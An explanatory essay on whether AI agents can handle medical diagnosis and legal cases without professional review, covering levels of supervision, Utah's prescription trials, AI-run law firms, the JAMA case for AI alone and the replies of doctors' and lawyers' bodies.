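# How far AI agents can be trusted to handle legal cases and medical diagnosis on their own

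## What it means for an AI agent to handle a case or a patient on its own

Software built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now do long stretches of professional work. In medicine it can question a patient, order blood tests and scans, propose a diagnosis and prepare a prescription. In law it can read a client's files, research a legal point and write the letters, claims and witness statements for a case. A doctor or lawyer usually checks the output before anyone relies on it. Regulators in Utah in the US and in England and Wales have begun to permit services in which AI does most of the work. Doctors, lawyers, companies and officials disagree about how much a professional should still check.

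### How an agent works

An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, choosing its own actions and using tools such as search, files or a patient record. Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a guide for programmers from the company that makes Claude, describes agents as typically just language models using tools in a loop. The model reads the task, forms a plan and issues a tool call, which is a short structured request such as "fetch the latest kidney results". Ordinary software carries out the request and returns the result as text, which the model reads before picking the next step. The loop ends when the model has finished the task or reached a limit set by the programmers, such as a maximum number of rounds. The model can also pause to ask a person for information or a decision.

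Anthropic distinguishes agents from workflows, in which programmers fix the order of the steps beforehand and the model only fills them in. A supervisor can inspect a workflow's sequence of steps once, before anyone uses it, but an agent decides its steps as it works, and an early mistake can carry through everything after it. Dinc and Ardic's *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support* adds two components that clinical agents often have. These are a memory, which keeps facts about the patient from one step or visit to the next, and a check on the agent's own output for missing data or contradictions, which can send the case to a clinician.

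*Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues, 2026) describes MIRA, a clinical agent run in a simulated emergency department. A second language model played the patient, answering from the notes of a real past case. MIRA starts with the patient's main complaint and has 11 tools, including ones for requesting examination findings, blood tests, scans, drugs and operations. In a case of appendicitis, it takes the history, makes an initial plan, requests the examination findings, orders laboratory tests and then imaging, starts medication, finds and requests the right operation, adjusts the drugs around the surgery and recommends admission. It picks blood tests from a fixed list of 246, so it can still order the wrong test but not a nonexistent one. MIRA closes the case by calling the admission tool with a working diagnosis. If it has not done so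 after 20 turns of conversation, the software forces it to.

*Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026), named for a company that sells AI to law firms, describes a legal task of the kind a partner gives to a junior lawyer. A client is involved in the fictional purchase of a software company for $458 million. The agent receives a short instruction and a folder of documents, in which eight important contracts are mixed with papers that may not matter, such as an annual report. It must find every change-of-control provision (a clause that takes effect when a company gets a new owner) and write a memorandum on the risks for the deal team and the board. Vals AI, a company that tests models, gives its legal agents six tools for such work: a command line, three tools for reading, writing and editing files, and two for searching them. The agent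 uses these to open the files, pick out the relevant ones, compare the clauses and draft the memorandum.

In a working hospital, MIRA's request for a drug could start treatment, whereas the memorandum has no effect until a lawyer sends it to somebody. Dinc and Ardic treat this distinction between recommending and executing as critical, and most of the argument about autonomy concerns the moment when an agent moves from one to the other.

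### Five levels of supervision

Whether an agent acts on its own depends on how it is deployed as well as on the agent itself. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, and a weak one can run unattended on a simple job. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) ties the permitted level of autonomy to how much accountability an organisation is willing to accept.

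Several scales of autonomy exist, and they cut the range at different points. Feng and colleagues sort agents by the part the user plays, from operator at one end to observer at the other. For law and medicine the more useful questions are whether a professional looks at a decision before or after it takes effect, and at how many decisions. That gives five levels:

- *The professional decides with AI advice.* The doctor or lawyer makes the decision with the AI's output in view, and is then an AI-aided professional.
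- *Approval before effect.* The agent prepares the decision, and a professional must accept it before it reaches the pharmacy, the client or the court.
- *Review after effect.* The decision takes effect at once, and a professional checks it later.
- *Sampled review.* Professionals check only a share of the decisions.
- *No review.* No professional looks at the decision unless something goes wrong.

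"AI alone" means that the output takes effect without a professional changing it, as it does at the last three levels. At any level, the agent may also pass a case to a human instead of deciding it, which is called escalation.

Most medical agents that plan tasks and call tools need a clinician's approval before their actions take effect. *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (2025), a survey, describes them as limited to drafting and queueing orders, which a clinician must review. The American Medical Association's *CPT Appendix S*, a guide to the codes for medical services, includes an arrangement in which the action goes ahead unless a doctor stops it in time. This protects the patient less than requiring approval, because the action also goes ahead if a busy doctor never opens the alert.

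Two small tasks show what changes from level to level. In the first, a patient who has taken lisinopril for blood pressure for years asks for another 90 days' supply. According to Medical Economics (2026), the system in one of Utah's trials checks such requests for new warning signs, drug interactions and contraindications (reasons the patient should not take the drug), then either sends the order to the pharmacy or defers to a clinician. Suppose the agent misses that another clinic has since prescribed spironolactone, which together with lisinopril can raise blood potassium to a dangerous level unless someone monitors it.

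In the second job, a company owes a self-employed plumber £3,000. Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm* describes how Garfield.Law, an English firm that uses AI to recover small debts, handles such a claim. The client uploads the invoice, and the system checks whether the claim is out of time and whether the debtor is solvent. It drafts a reminder or a formal letter before action and deals with the reply. If the debtor still does not pay, the system can issue the claim. It can then apply for default judgment if the defendant does not respond, or answer the defence and prepare the papers for trial. Suppose an agent doing this work names the company's director on the claim form instead of the company.

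| Level | Repeat prescription | Small debt claim |
|---|---|---|
| Professional decides with AI advice | The agent lists the patient's drugs and suggests renewal. The doctor writes the prescription and can notice the interaction while doing so. | The agent suggests wording. The solicitor decides whom to sue, fills in the form and can notice the wrong name before filing. |
| Approval before effect | The agent prepares the order and a doctor accepts or rejects it. The error comes to light before the pharmacy has the order, if the doctor reads the record. | The agent prepares the form and a solicitor approves it. The error comes to light before filing, if the solicitor compares the form with the invoice. |
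| Review after effect | The agent sends the order. A doctor reads the file days later and telephones the patient, who may already be taking both drugs. | The agent files the claim. A solicitor finds the error the following week, and the firm may need the court's permission to change the defendant. |
| Sampled review | The agent sends the order. If doctors check one renewal in twenty, this one probably goes unread. | The agent files the claim. The director's reply will probably expose the error before the firm's sample does. |
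| No review | The agent sends the order. A pharmacist, a later blood test or the patient's illness reveals the error. | The agent files the claim. The director points out the error, or ignores the papers and learns of the judgment when someone comes to enforce it. |

A professional can still prevent the error in the second row, but in the third somebody has to repair it afterwards. Checking also serves a different purpose when doctors read only a sample of files, because it mainly measures how often the agent goes wrong and rescues few individual patients. If the agent makes this mistake once in a thousand renewals and doctors read one file in twenty, they will see the mistake once in every 20,000 renewals, on average.

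A service can move along the scale as confidence in it grows. Utah's trials are designed to move from approval before a decision takes effect to review afterwards, and then to review of a sample. Garfield's founder, Philip Young, told Legal Futures at the launch in 2025 that he was watching every document and planned to move to sampling based on risk. *Future of law* (Thomas, 2026) reports that in April 2026 a lawyer was still checking the documents that language models wrote before the firm issued them.

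Garfield's clients must also approve each step, so the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, describes the system as not autonomous. But a client's approval is a different safeguard from a professional's, because the plumber can confirm the sum and the dates but may not know that suing the director is a mistake.

### The parts of the job

Handling a patient or a legal case involves several tasks, and each can have its own level of supervision. A clinician takes a history, orders and reads tests, makes a diagnosis, chooses a treatment and follows the patient up. A lawyer takes in the client's facts and documents, researches the law, drafts, files, negotiates and appears at a hearing. Some tasks are narrow. With a repeat prescription, for example, a doctor has already made the diagnosis and chosen the drug. Ferber and colleagues, whose agent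 covers the work from history-taking to admission, expect hospitals to begin with limited tasks such as assembling a set of laboratory tests, with a physician reviewing the result.

One of Garfield's cases shows the same division in law. Slaughter and May, a London law firm, reports that a freelance consultant used the service to claim £7,000 in unpaid fees. The AI platform generated the letter before claim, prepared and issued the claim, responded to the defence and counterclaim, drafted four witness statements and compiled the trial bundle. A barrister then argued the case, which depended on whether an oral agreement existed and what its terms were, and the consultant won. The AI was not allowed to do legal research, because the SRA had authorised the firm on the basis that its system could not propose case law, where language models are prone to invent references.

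An AI system and a human can also split a single part of the job. LawFairy, a second AI-based firm that the SRA has authorised, works on immigration. Its head of commercial told Thomas that the system decides questions that depend on objective criteria in the immigration rules, and flags for human input those that require evaluation, such as whether an applicant is credible. Sönke Lund, a lawyer interviewed for the same article, warned that the facts of a case may fall under an exception that the encoded rules do not capture, and nothing would then prompt the system to flag it.

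When an agent and a person divide the work, the agent's errors can carry over into the person's part. A doctor who makes a diagnosis from a history that an agent took can reason only from the answers to the questions the agent asked. A barrister has the same problem if an agent takes a witness statement and leaves out half of a conversation.

### Licences, unauthorised practice and the standard of care

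States allow only licensed people or firms to do certain things, such as prescribe many drugs or conduct litigation for someone else. To get a licence, a person must usually pass exams and satisfy a regulator that they are of good character, and the regulator can later discipline them or revoke the licence. Licensing also lets the public know who is answerable. The SRA authorised the firm Garfield, not its software, and stressed that named solicitors remain responsible for all the system's outputs and that the firm must carry insurance.

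Unauthorised practice is when someone without a licence does work that the law reserves for licensed lawyers or doctors. The ban on it applies to an agent that prescribes and to a company that lets it. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) notes that state and federal laws do not technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, and that Utah waived those requirements for its trials.

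Permission to act is separate from liability for acting badly. Courts judge negligence against the standard of care, which is the level of skill the law expects of a reasonable practitioner. A patient or client who sues must generally show that the work fell below that standard and that the failure caused the harm. The Utah Department of Commerce waives certain licensing enforcement for the companies in its trials but leaves patients' legal remedies in place. When a human doctor is sued, the court normally examines the skill of the person who holds the licence. When an agent acts alone, somebody has to decide whose skill sets the standard and who is competent to say whether the agent meets it. Utah's medical licensing board and its AI office already disagree about who is competent to judge. According to the law firm Hooper Lundy, the board considers itself best placed to assess whether a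 decision to refill a prescription meets the standard of care, while the office has found that the system it oversees does meet it.

### How medicine and law differ

A biopsy, a scan or the course of the illness often shows eventually whether a diagnosis was right, though this may take months, and a patient who recovers anyway may never learn of a mistake. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration oversees medical devices, including much of the software sold for diagnosis or treatment. Legal software has no equivalent regulator, so control falls to the lawyers who use it, their regulators and the courts.

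In a lawsuit, the opponent gains by finding errors, so mistakes in a contested claim tend to surface quickly and harm the client. An undefended claim lacks that check, and so does a badly drafted contract, whose flaws can go unnoticed for years until the parties quarrel. Some legal errors are final, because a claimant who files after the time limit can lose a good claim. Many legal questions also have no agreed right answer. Two competent lawyers could have advised Garfield's client differently about the oral agreement, and a defeat in court would not have proved either of them careless. For the same reason, legal agent benchmarks rely on marking criteria written by experts, whereas a test of diagnosis can use the diagnosis the hospital recorded.

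### Three views

Some people think AI alone will do better than professionals using AI. Young told Thomas that lawyers so rarely change Garfield's work that their checking may soon add more risk than it removes. Others think a licensed professional must make every decision. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) took that position on repeat prescriptions when it called for the immediate suspension of one of the state's trials. Still others would grant autonomy one task at a time. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) took this approach in its reply to the board, which described each of its agreements as "a controlled test" of one way of delivering a regulated service.

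## The view that AI alone will give better results than professionals using AI

*Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, published in the medical journal JAMA in August 2026, is the best-known case for this view. Ezekiel Emanuel, a bioethicist and former White House health policy adviser, wrote it with Abe Baker-Butler, a research fellow at the University of Pennsylvania, and the businessmen Neal and Vinod Khosla. The American Medical Association (AMA) and the American College of Physicians both hold that AI should only support a doctor's decisions. Emanuel and his coauthors instead expect AI alone to give better care in the parts of medicine that consist of thinking, and they expect a supervising doctor to make that care worse.

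Politicians have begun to say similar things. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, said that AI can give patients a second opinion "much better informed than any doctor in the country" (Landi, 2026, *RFK Jr.'s AI claims spark physician backlash*). The JAMA essay goes further than Kennedy, whose claim was still about advice.

Neal Khosla and his father, Vinod, who co-wrote the essay, would profit if it turned out to be right. Neal is chief executive of Curai Health, an online primary care company that uses AI. Vinod is a venture capitalist with money in both Curai and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Emanuel is a venture partner at Oak HC/FT, an investment firm with healthcare holdings, according to *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI*, a hostile column in The Medical Republic. The oncologist Vinay Prasad, who finds the essay's central claim plausible, responds that most JAMA essays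 come from people who profit from what they recommend.

An interest of this kind could do most harm by biasing the choice of evidence, and one choice does look uneven. The authors dismissed a pooled analysis of 83 studies that found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of the studies used older versions of ChatGPT. Yet epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) shows that they rely on a trial of GPT-4, also long superseded, to argue that doctors do worse with AI than AI does alone. This inconsistency hardly affects the question of how well AI performs, since newer models are stronger. It matters more for the claim about supervision, because a trial with an old model cannot show how doctors would work with a new one.

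### The argument step by step

The essay covers five tasks: getting the relevant information from a patient, listing the possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows the guidelines, and managing chronic diseases. It claims that AI already equals or beats licensed doctors at all five, based mostly on tests with simulated patients and written cases. The argument is as follows, with its unstated assumptions added.

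1. AI alone already equals or outperforms doctors alone at the five tasks. (Empirical.)
2. The gap will widen, because AI is improving fast while doctors who lean on it lose skill. (Empirical, and partly a forecast.)
3. Once AI alone is consistently better than humans alone at a task, it is also better than humans and AI together. (Empirical.)
4. Better performance at these tasks means better health for patients. (Empirical, and mostly left implicit.)
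5. Whatever else a doctor adds is worth less to patients than the accuracy lost by keeping the doctor involved. (A value judgement, which Emanuel and Baker-Butler defended later, in answer to a critic.)

The conclusion is that AI alone will provide the best care available for these tasks in "some, maybe many, workflows by 2030", and that health systems should prepare for it now.

This forecast is narrower than some headlines about it suggest. It excludes radiology, where AI alone has not reliably beaten doctors, and still leaves surgery and childbirth to human hands. Emanuel told Southwick (2026), in *Ezekiel Emanuel*, that widespread use must wait until somebody has settled how regulators will approve such systems, who is liable for their mistakes and who pays. Vinod Khosla, an investor in his son's company, discloses in *Medicine Needs to Get Serious About AI* that doctors still supervise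 its AI assistants. He and his co-author ask for experiments with AI in control.

### Why a doctor's review might make things worse

The case for removing doctors depends on the claim that their checking does harm, because a hospital could otherwise accept that AI is better than its doctors and still keep them as a check. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) bases this claim on a pooled analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them medical. It reports that adding AI helped people who were better than the AI, but adding people to an AI that was better than them lowered its performance. It also cites chess, where for some years the best teams of humans and computers could beat a computer playing alone, but by 2017 no longer could.

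The mechanism is simple arithmetic. A reviewer can change the result only by overruling the AI, which helps when the AI is wrong and does harm when it is right. Suppose an AI gets 950 cases out of 1,000 right. A doctor reviews them all, corrects 20 of the 50 errors, and changes 30 right answers to wrong ones. The total falls to 940. In general, if *e* is the AI's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that the doctor corrects and *s* the share of its right answers that the doctor spoils, review raises accuracy only when

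*c* × *e* > *s* × (1 − *e*).

As *e* shrinks, the doctor has fewer errors to catch and more right answers to wrongly override. Emanuel gave Southwick the example of an AI that is right 99.9% of the time. To improve on that AI's results, even a doctor who caught every error would have to wrongly override fewer than one in 999 of its right answers. Doctors may well override more than that. About three-quarters of studies find that people distrust and override advice from algorithms even after learning that it is more accurate, and the tendency is strongest among experts.

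But the claim could fail, because the inequality depends on how reviewers behave as well as on how good the AI is. A doctor who may overrule the AI only on finding a recorded allergy to the drug will almost never turn a right decision into a wrong one, and that check stays useful however accurate the AI becomes. The inequality also counts all errors as equal, when one missed heart attack is worse than many unnecessary blood tests. So a doctor can be worse than the AI on average and still worth having for certain decisions, if the hospital can tell in advance which ones.

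The word "hybrid" is also a problem because it is applied to any arrangement that combines a doctor with AI. In the GPT-4 trial, doctors worked through cases themselves and could consult a chatbot. That resembles a professional deciding with AI advice more than approval before effect, where the doctor starts from a finished decision.

The deskilling argument is that doctors lose skill as they come to rely on AI. Endoscopists, who look for growths in the bowel with a camera, have shown signs of this after working with AI that points the growths out. If the same happens to other doctors, they will become worse reviewers just as the AI's errors become rarer and harder to spot. This supports removing doctors from routine decisions. But deskilling is also a problem for that proposal, because hospitals will need doctors who can work unaided when a power cut or cyberattack takes the computers down,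 as Emanuel accepts. A hospital that hands routine decisions to AI would have to keep those doctors in practice some other way.

### What doctors have said in reply

*Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* disputes the assumption that better performance at the tasks means better health. Ranji uses Donabedian's triad, which divides the quality of healthcare into structure (staff, equipment and organisation), process (what clinicians do for the patient) and outcome (what then happens to the patient's health). All five of the essay's tasks are processes. Ranji points out that hospitals have spent decades improving processes that were easy to measure, and have sometimes found that patients did no better. His example is a randomised trial in Kenyan primary care clinics, in which an AI system improved the records of diagnoses and treatment plans but did not change how often treatment failed.

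The Kenyan system advised clinicians, so the trial does not show what AI alone would have achieved there. It does show that a better process can fail to produce better outcomes, which is enough to support Ranji's objection. The objection is strongest for prescribing, because a treatment can follow the guideline and still be wrong for the patient. It is weaker against one trial cited in support of AI alone, in which patients with type 2 diabetes adjusted their insulin with the help of a voice-based AI. They reached their optimal dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under a doctor's direction. Time to optimal dose is much closer to an outcome than adherence to a guideline is, though the trial covered only a single narrow task.

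Emanuel concedes that few of the studies took place in ordinary clinical care. Eric Topol, a cardiologist who writes about AI, concluded from this that the case for AI alone "remains unproven". Emanuel told Southwick that the rules on regulation, liability and payment prevent the necessary trials. He has a point, since nobody can measure how AI alone performs in a clinic that requires a doctor's approval, but the evidence is still missing.

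Robert Wachter, a physician whose book *A Giant Leap* the essay criticises by name, expects the best tier of medicine to be doctors with AI and calls AI-only care the "economy class". He agrees with much of the essay, accepting that AI will often beat doctors when given well-organised facts and that doctors who intervene may get in the way. The dispute in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (Wachter, 2026), which includes a reply by Emanuel and Baker-Butler, is over whether AI can get the facts for itself and what else a doctor is for.

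Wachter cited an Oxford study in which lay people using a chatbot did much worse than the chatbot did when given a complete written case. He argued that patients usually do not know which details matter. Emanuel and Baker-Butler answer that the participants were describing somebody else's illness. One participant turned "the worst headache of their life" into a bad headache, which a person in that much pain would be unlikely to do. They add that a Google system questioned patient-actors better than doctors did, and that in 461 real visits, an AI that had interviewed the patients online recommended better treatment than the doctors who then saw them.

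The headache example is a fair criticism of the Oxford study, but it addresses only part of Wachter's point. A patient will not understate the pain, yet may not think to mention a new tablet or a recent fall, so the AI has to ask. The study of 461 visits is better evidence that AI can do this. However, researchers judged the recommendations in that study, so it doesn't answer Ranji's question about outcomes.

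A reader commenting on Prasad's post argued that when an expert prepares a test case, its facts are already correct, so a doctor reviewing the AI's answer can correct only the reasoning. Real records contain old errors that later notes copy, and the commenter described one that listed a patient as both pregnant and due for prostate cancer screening. If this is right, experiments on prepared cases understate what a doctor adds. Jolene Ackerson, a former physician assistant, made a related point in Advisory Board's *AI and physicians* (2026). In intensive care, she more than once acted on a feeling that a patient had changed, although the scans and scores were stable, and she was right to do so. Such cases show that a clinician at the bedside can notice something missing from the data, but anyone deciding whether to prefer that feeling to an accurate AI would also need to know how often it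 is wrong.

The other dispute is about what a doctor is for. Wachter compares doctors to hotel doormen, whose other duties a hotel discovers only after replacing them with an automatic door. John Whyte, chief executive of the AMA, said Emanuel might be right about the tasks, "but medicine is not a collection of tasks". Emanuel and Baker-Butler reply that, unlike keeping a doorman, keeping a doctor involved in decisions will lead to deaths if the doctor makes them less accurate. They cite an estimate of about 12 million wrong diagnoses a year.

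Their reply assumes that review lowers accuracy, so it cannot be used to defend that claim. If review does lower accuracy, patients would have to choose between a more accurate service and one with a doctor in charge, and Wachter expects many to go on valuing the doctor. Prasad suggests that the choice need not be so stark, because a nurse could comfort a cancer patient while AI handles the treatment plan. Emanuel himself expects the public to forgive a death caused by a human more readily than one caused by a machine. If people still hold that view after reflection, a lower death rate will not be enough to persuade them to accept AI alone, and no clinical trial can show whether they are wrong.

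### The same argument in law

Arguments for this view are more scattered in law. Richard and Daniel Susskind argued in *The Future of the Professions* (2015) that people want the results professionals deliver rather than the professionals themselves, and that increasingly capable machines will produce many of those results without them. In 2024 Adam Unikowsky, a lawyer who argues cases before the US Supreme Court, gave the briefs from 37 of the court's cases to Claude 3 Opus, an early Anthropic model, and reported that it reached the court's result in 27. Both arguments are about what machines can do unaided. Philip Young, the founder of Garfield, comes closer to the JAMA essay when he says that lawyers' checking may soon add more risk than it removes. Like the Khoslas, he has a business that would gain from less checking by professionals.

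Lawyers who review an AI's work, like doctors, can introduce errors as well as correct them. A solicitor who rewrites a sound letter of claim, for example, can weaken it. Invented cases are unusually easy to catch, however, because anyone can look up the reference and find within minutes that the case does not exist. A lawyer who checks only for invented cases will spoil almost no good work, so the check is worth doing until software can do it as reliably.

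It is harder to establish that AI is consistently better than the professional in law than in medicine, where a biopsy can confirm a diagnosis. In the ten cases where Claude and the court differed, Unikowsky often found Claude's reasoning more persuasive, but no comparable test can show which of them was right. The claim is easier to test on work with a checkable answer, such as whether the deadline to sue over a debt has passed.

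Medicine and law also differ in who gains from better work. If AI improves the treatment of two patients, both can recover, but if it improves the arguments on both sides of a lawsuit, one side still loses. The public would benefit only if decisions became cheaper or fairer, and a higher score on a drafting test does not show that either would happen. Lawyers also owe duties to the court, including a duty not to mislead it, so a client's satisfaction with AI alone would not be enough to decide whether to allow it.

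Cost, however, is a reason to use AI alone. A plumber who is owed £3,000 may write the debt off if a solicitor's fees would consume much of it. Emanuel and his co-authors set out to show that AI alone is better than a doctor with AI, but it has a lower standard to meet for the plumber, who would otherwise have no help at all.

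## The view that a licensed professional must make every decision

The main professional bodies in American medicine and law accept that an agent may prepare a decision, but they want a licensed person to make it. The American Medical Association announced in June 2026 that AI should be an assistive tool, not an autonomous decision-maker (*AMA policies to ensure AI supports—not replaces—physician judgment*). Lawyers' bodies base a similar position on duties that lawyers already owe. The American Bar Association (ABA), whose model rules of conduct most states have adopted in some form, applied those duties to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512 of July 2024.

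Doctors and lawyers earn money from work that only they may do, so their associations have a financial interest in whether AI agents may do it too. Investors in medical AI also have a financial interest, so the arguments of both groups need testing.

### The doctors' case

The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents 163,000 internists, related specialists and medical students, opposes any plan to let AI approve prescription renewals without a doctor's review at the time. It explained why in a June letter to Utah's Medical Licensing Board about Doctronic, a company whose AI renews prescriptions in one of the state's trials. The College argues that a renewal is often a harder clinical decision than it looks, because the right answer can depend on new symptoms, blood tests, other illnesses, side effects and whether the patient has been taking the drug. A refill request may also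 be a doctor's chance to discover that the patient is getting worse.

The College also does not accept a high rate of agreement between the AI and reviewing doctors as proof of safety. It is right, because the AI and a doctor will agree if both miss the same drug interaction, and even at 99% agreement the other 1% could include dangerous errors. The College treats the renewals that doctors rejected as a reason to keep doctors involved, but this follows only if the doctors were right to reject them.

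The AMA's position covers more than prescriptions. Its June resolution calls for AI tools to "be used at the direction of the treating physician", as quoted in *AMA adopts policy pushing back on AI* (2026). Pierce, in *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert*, reports that the association also opposes letting autonomous systems replace a doctor's review when insurers decide what to cover.

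Some who share this general outlook would make exceptions. *Beyond autonomy* (2026), a radiology commentary that argues for AI "teammates" rather than AI doctors, accepts autonomy for low-risk, high-volume tasks. Its example is ChestLink, which reads chest X-rays without a radiologist. ChestLink missed about one abnormal X-ray in a thousand (a sensitivity of 99.9%) and reported 36.4% of the normal ones by itself. Allowing this exception means accepting that the need for a human to decide depends on the task.

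### The rules for lawyers

Under the ABA's Opinion 512, a lawyer remains fully responsible for work done with AI, but how much they must check depends on the tool and the task. A lawyer who has tested a tool on some of a client's contracts and found its summaries accurate does not necessarily have to read the rest. The ABA already permits something close to sampled review for contract summaries.

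Several state bars have since written about agents. *Chatbots and AI Agent Communications* (Oregon State Bar, 2026) allows lawyers to let chatbots talk to clients and potential clients, with conditions. *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (State Bar of California, 2026) forbids lawyers to let an agent decide substantive legal questions, give legal advice or file pleadings without meaningful supervision and review. The Florida Bar may go further. *Florida Bar takes aim at agentic AI in new proposed guidelines* (Robert, 2026) describes a draft opinion under which agents should never negotiate claims or take depositions (sworn questioning before trial). A committee is due to vote on the draft in December 2026, and a final vote is likely in the spring.

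Courts have made lawyers responsible for the papers they sign. Under New York's Part 161, in force since June 2026, a lawyer who signs a court paper certifies that it contains no invented cases or statutes. Florida has adopted a similar rule, according to the State Bar of Wisconsin's *Ethics Watch*. In England and Wales, the Solicitors Regulation Authority warned in August 2026 that every authority put before a court must be genuine, relevant and verifiable, and that relying on AI output would be no defence.

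Rafael Patron, an AI specialist, argues in Legal Futures' *AI in law firms* (2026) that such rules catch only the crudest errors. He imagines a partner who receives a trainee's AI-drafted note on whether a claim is out of time. All six authorities cited are real and the conclusion is convincing, so the partner signs it off without testing the reasoning. A junior's own draft would usually show where the writer was unsure, in a hedged sentence or a thin paragraph, but the AI's draft reads as finished throughout, even if it applies the wrong legal test.

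### Fifty steps before a lawyer looks

Suppose a homeowner sues a builder over a leaking roof, and the builder's lawyer has an agent prepare the defence. The agent takes fifty steps before the lawyer reviews its work, including searching the builder's emails, picking out the relevant ones, researching the law and writing a draft. At step eight it skips a thread headed "kitchen", in which the homeowner also agreed to cheaper roofing felt, and every later step builds on that omission. Even if each step had only a 1% chance of error, about 40% of such jobs would contain at least one error, assuming the errors are independent and the agent corrects none of them.

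The State Bar of California defines competence in two parts. Before using the agent, the lawyer must understand what data it can reach, when it acts unprompted and how it tends to fail, and must reassess it periodically because models change. The lawyer must then apply independent judgment to the output, which takes more than removing invented citations. Here the important decision was to skip the thread, and the draft doesn't show it. To find it, the lawyer would need either a record of what the agent set aside or enough knowledge of the file to notice the gap.

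Supervision is harder to adapt. The ABA's Rule 5.3 makes lawyers responsible for the conduct of people without a law licence who work for them, such as paralegals. In 2012 the ABA changed "Assistants" in the rule's title to "Assistance" and expanded its comments on the rule to cover services that rely on technology. Meyers and Adler (2026), in *Who supervises the system?*, argue that this framework covers the tool but not the workflow. Meyers chairs the US law firm Akerman, and Adler directs its AI governance. A lawyer can ask a paralegal why she skipped the thread and expect her to learn from the mistake, whereas an agent, they write, has "no license to lose or judgment to train". In their view, lawyers now have to supervise "a system of delegated decisions". The builder's lawyer does much of that work before step one, by choosing which folders the agent may open, what it must log and when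 it must stop and ask. The National Law Review's *From Human-in-the-Loop to Human-at-the-Helm* (2026) also argues that lawyers must control what an agent may do as well as check what it wrote.

The duty of candour forbids a lawyer to mislead the court. California's lawyers must not let an agent file documents or communicate with a court on its own, so none of the fifty steps should have reached the judge. A review at the end can therefore satisfy this duty, as long as the lawyer compares the draft's facts with the file. A check of the citations alone would miss a false statement that the parties never discussed the felt.

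Lawyers cannot leave confidentiality checks until the end, because they cannot retrieve the builder's emails once the agent has sent them to an outside service. The State Bar of California therefore tells lawyers to limit an agent's access beforehand, and forbids them to let it send client information outside the firm without safeguards and human review. Opinion 512 also requires lawyers to get a client's informed consent before entering the client's information into a tool that learns from what its users type.

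The State Bar of California holds lawyers responsible for "reviewing and approving all outputs, decisions, advice, and filings". Read literally, that covers all fifty steps, and a lawyer who approved each one would save little time by using the agent. Patron expects supervision that re-examines everything to become unmanageable, and would sort tasks by the consequences of an error. A lawyer who follows that advice no longer makes every decision, only those that seemed important in advance, and would probably not have reviewed the thread headed "kitchen".

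### What the record leaves out

The College's account of renewals relies on the argument that a professional sees things that are not in the record. The same is true in law. A client may ask to win but also hope to keep working with the other side, and a good lawyer can hear this in how the client talks about the other side. When a witness hesitates during a deposition, the lawyer can notice and ask another question.

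But a doctor who approves renewals on a screen may see only what the agent saw, and has to contact the patient to learn more. This argument therefore supports an appointment better than it supports approval. An agent can ask about most of the items on the College's list, including side effects and missed doses, but it may miss what the patient doesn't mention, such as weight loss that a doctor would notice when the patient walked in. That is a good reason to see patients in person from time to time, but a weak reason to have a stranger sign each renewal in between. The AMA's demand that the *treating* physician direct the AI makes more sense, because a doctor who has known a patient for years may remember things that nobody wrote down.

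### Somebody to answer for the decision

Professionals who betray a patient or client can lose their licence and livelihood, but a software agent has neither to lose. The College says clear lines of responsibility must exist before anyone reduces doctors' review. Patron cites Professor Rocky Scopelliti's view that AI can do the work but cannot take on the duty.

A licence also matters before anything goes wrong. A doctor whose employer profits from prescription renewals still has a duty to the patient to refuse an unsafe one. An agent has no such duty of its own, and the company that runs it can change its instructions. The same concern applies to insurers, which save money when their systems refuse treatment.

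However, a person can be responsible for a decision without having made it. The SRA holds named solicitors responsible for everything that Garfield's debt-recovery system produces, and the firm plans to have them check only a sample. This arrangement is fair if the solicitors can inspect, change and stop the system. But a lawyer who must sign for fifty steps with no practical way to examine them, or a doctor who must approve hundreds of renewals in a day, takes the blame for harm they had little chance to prevent.

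The point about loyalty is harder to answer. Someone who is free to refuse the company must still decide how the agent will treat patients, but could do so when setting the agent's rules rather than at every renewal.

### One error, many patients

A doctor who is wrong about a drug endangers only their own patients, but an agent that makes the same mistake endangers everyone it serves. Suppose a million prescription renewals produce 1,000 errors, whether a thousand doctors or a single agent handles them. The doctors' errors will probably be spread over many drugs, while the agent's could all affect people who take the same two drugs. In law, an agent that miscalculates the filing deadline for one type of claim could ruin every such claim it handles before a court rejects the first.

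Errors can also multiply when agents work together, and the State Bar of California warns that several agents can compound a bias. *Beyond autonomy* describes a Stanford experiment in which researchers chose the best agent for each part of a diagnosis and combined them. The combined system was right in 67.7% of cases, compared with 77.4% for a system whose agents were individually weaker but better integrated. High scores on the separate parts of a job are therefore poor evidence of how well a system will do the whole job.

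However, a shared error is easier to fix, because once someone finds it, the maker can correct the agent everywhere at once, whereas a thousand doctors with different bad habits need retraining one by one. The number of people harmed depends mostly on how soon someone notices the error. Having a professional approve every decision helps if reviewers pool what they find, but a doctor who corrects one odd prescription renewal will not see a pattern. Starting with few patients and watching for clusters of similar errors addresses the danger more directly. Each new version of the model would need the same precautions, because it may have new errors.

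### Keeping the skill alive

People learn professional judgment by making decisions, at first under supervision. If agents take over the routine cases, fewer people will know how to handle the difficult ones. In law, this might affect trainees first, because they learn partly by writing the notes and letters that agents can now draft.

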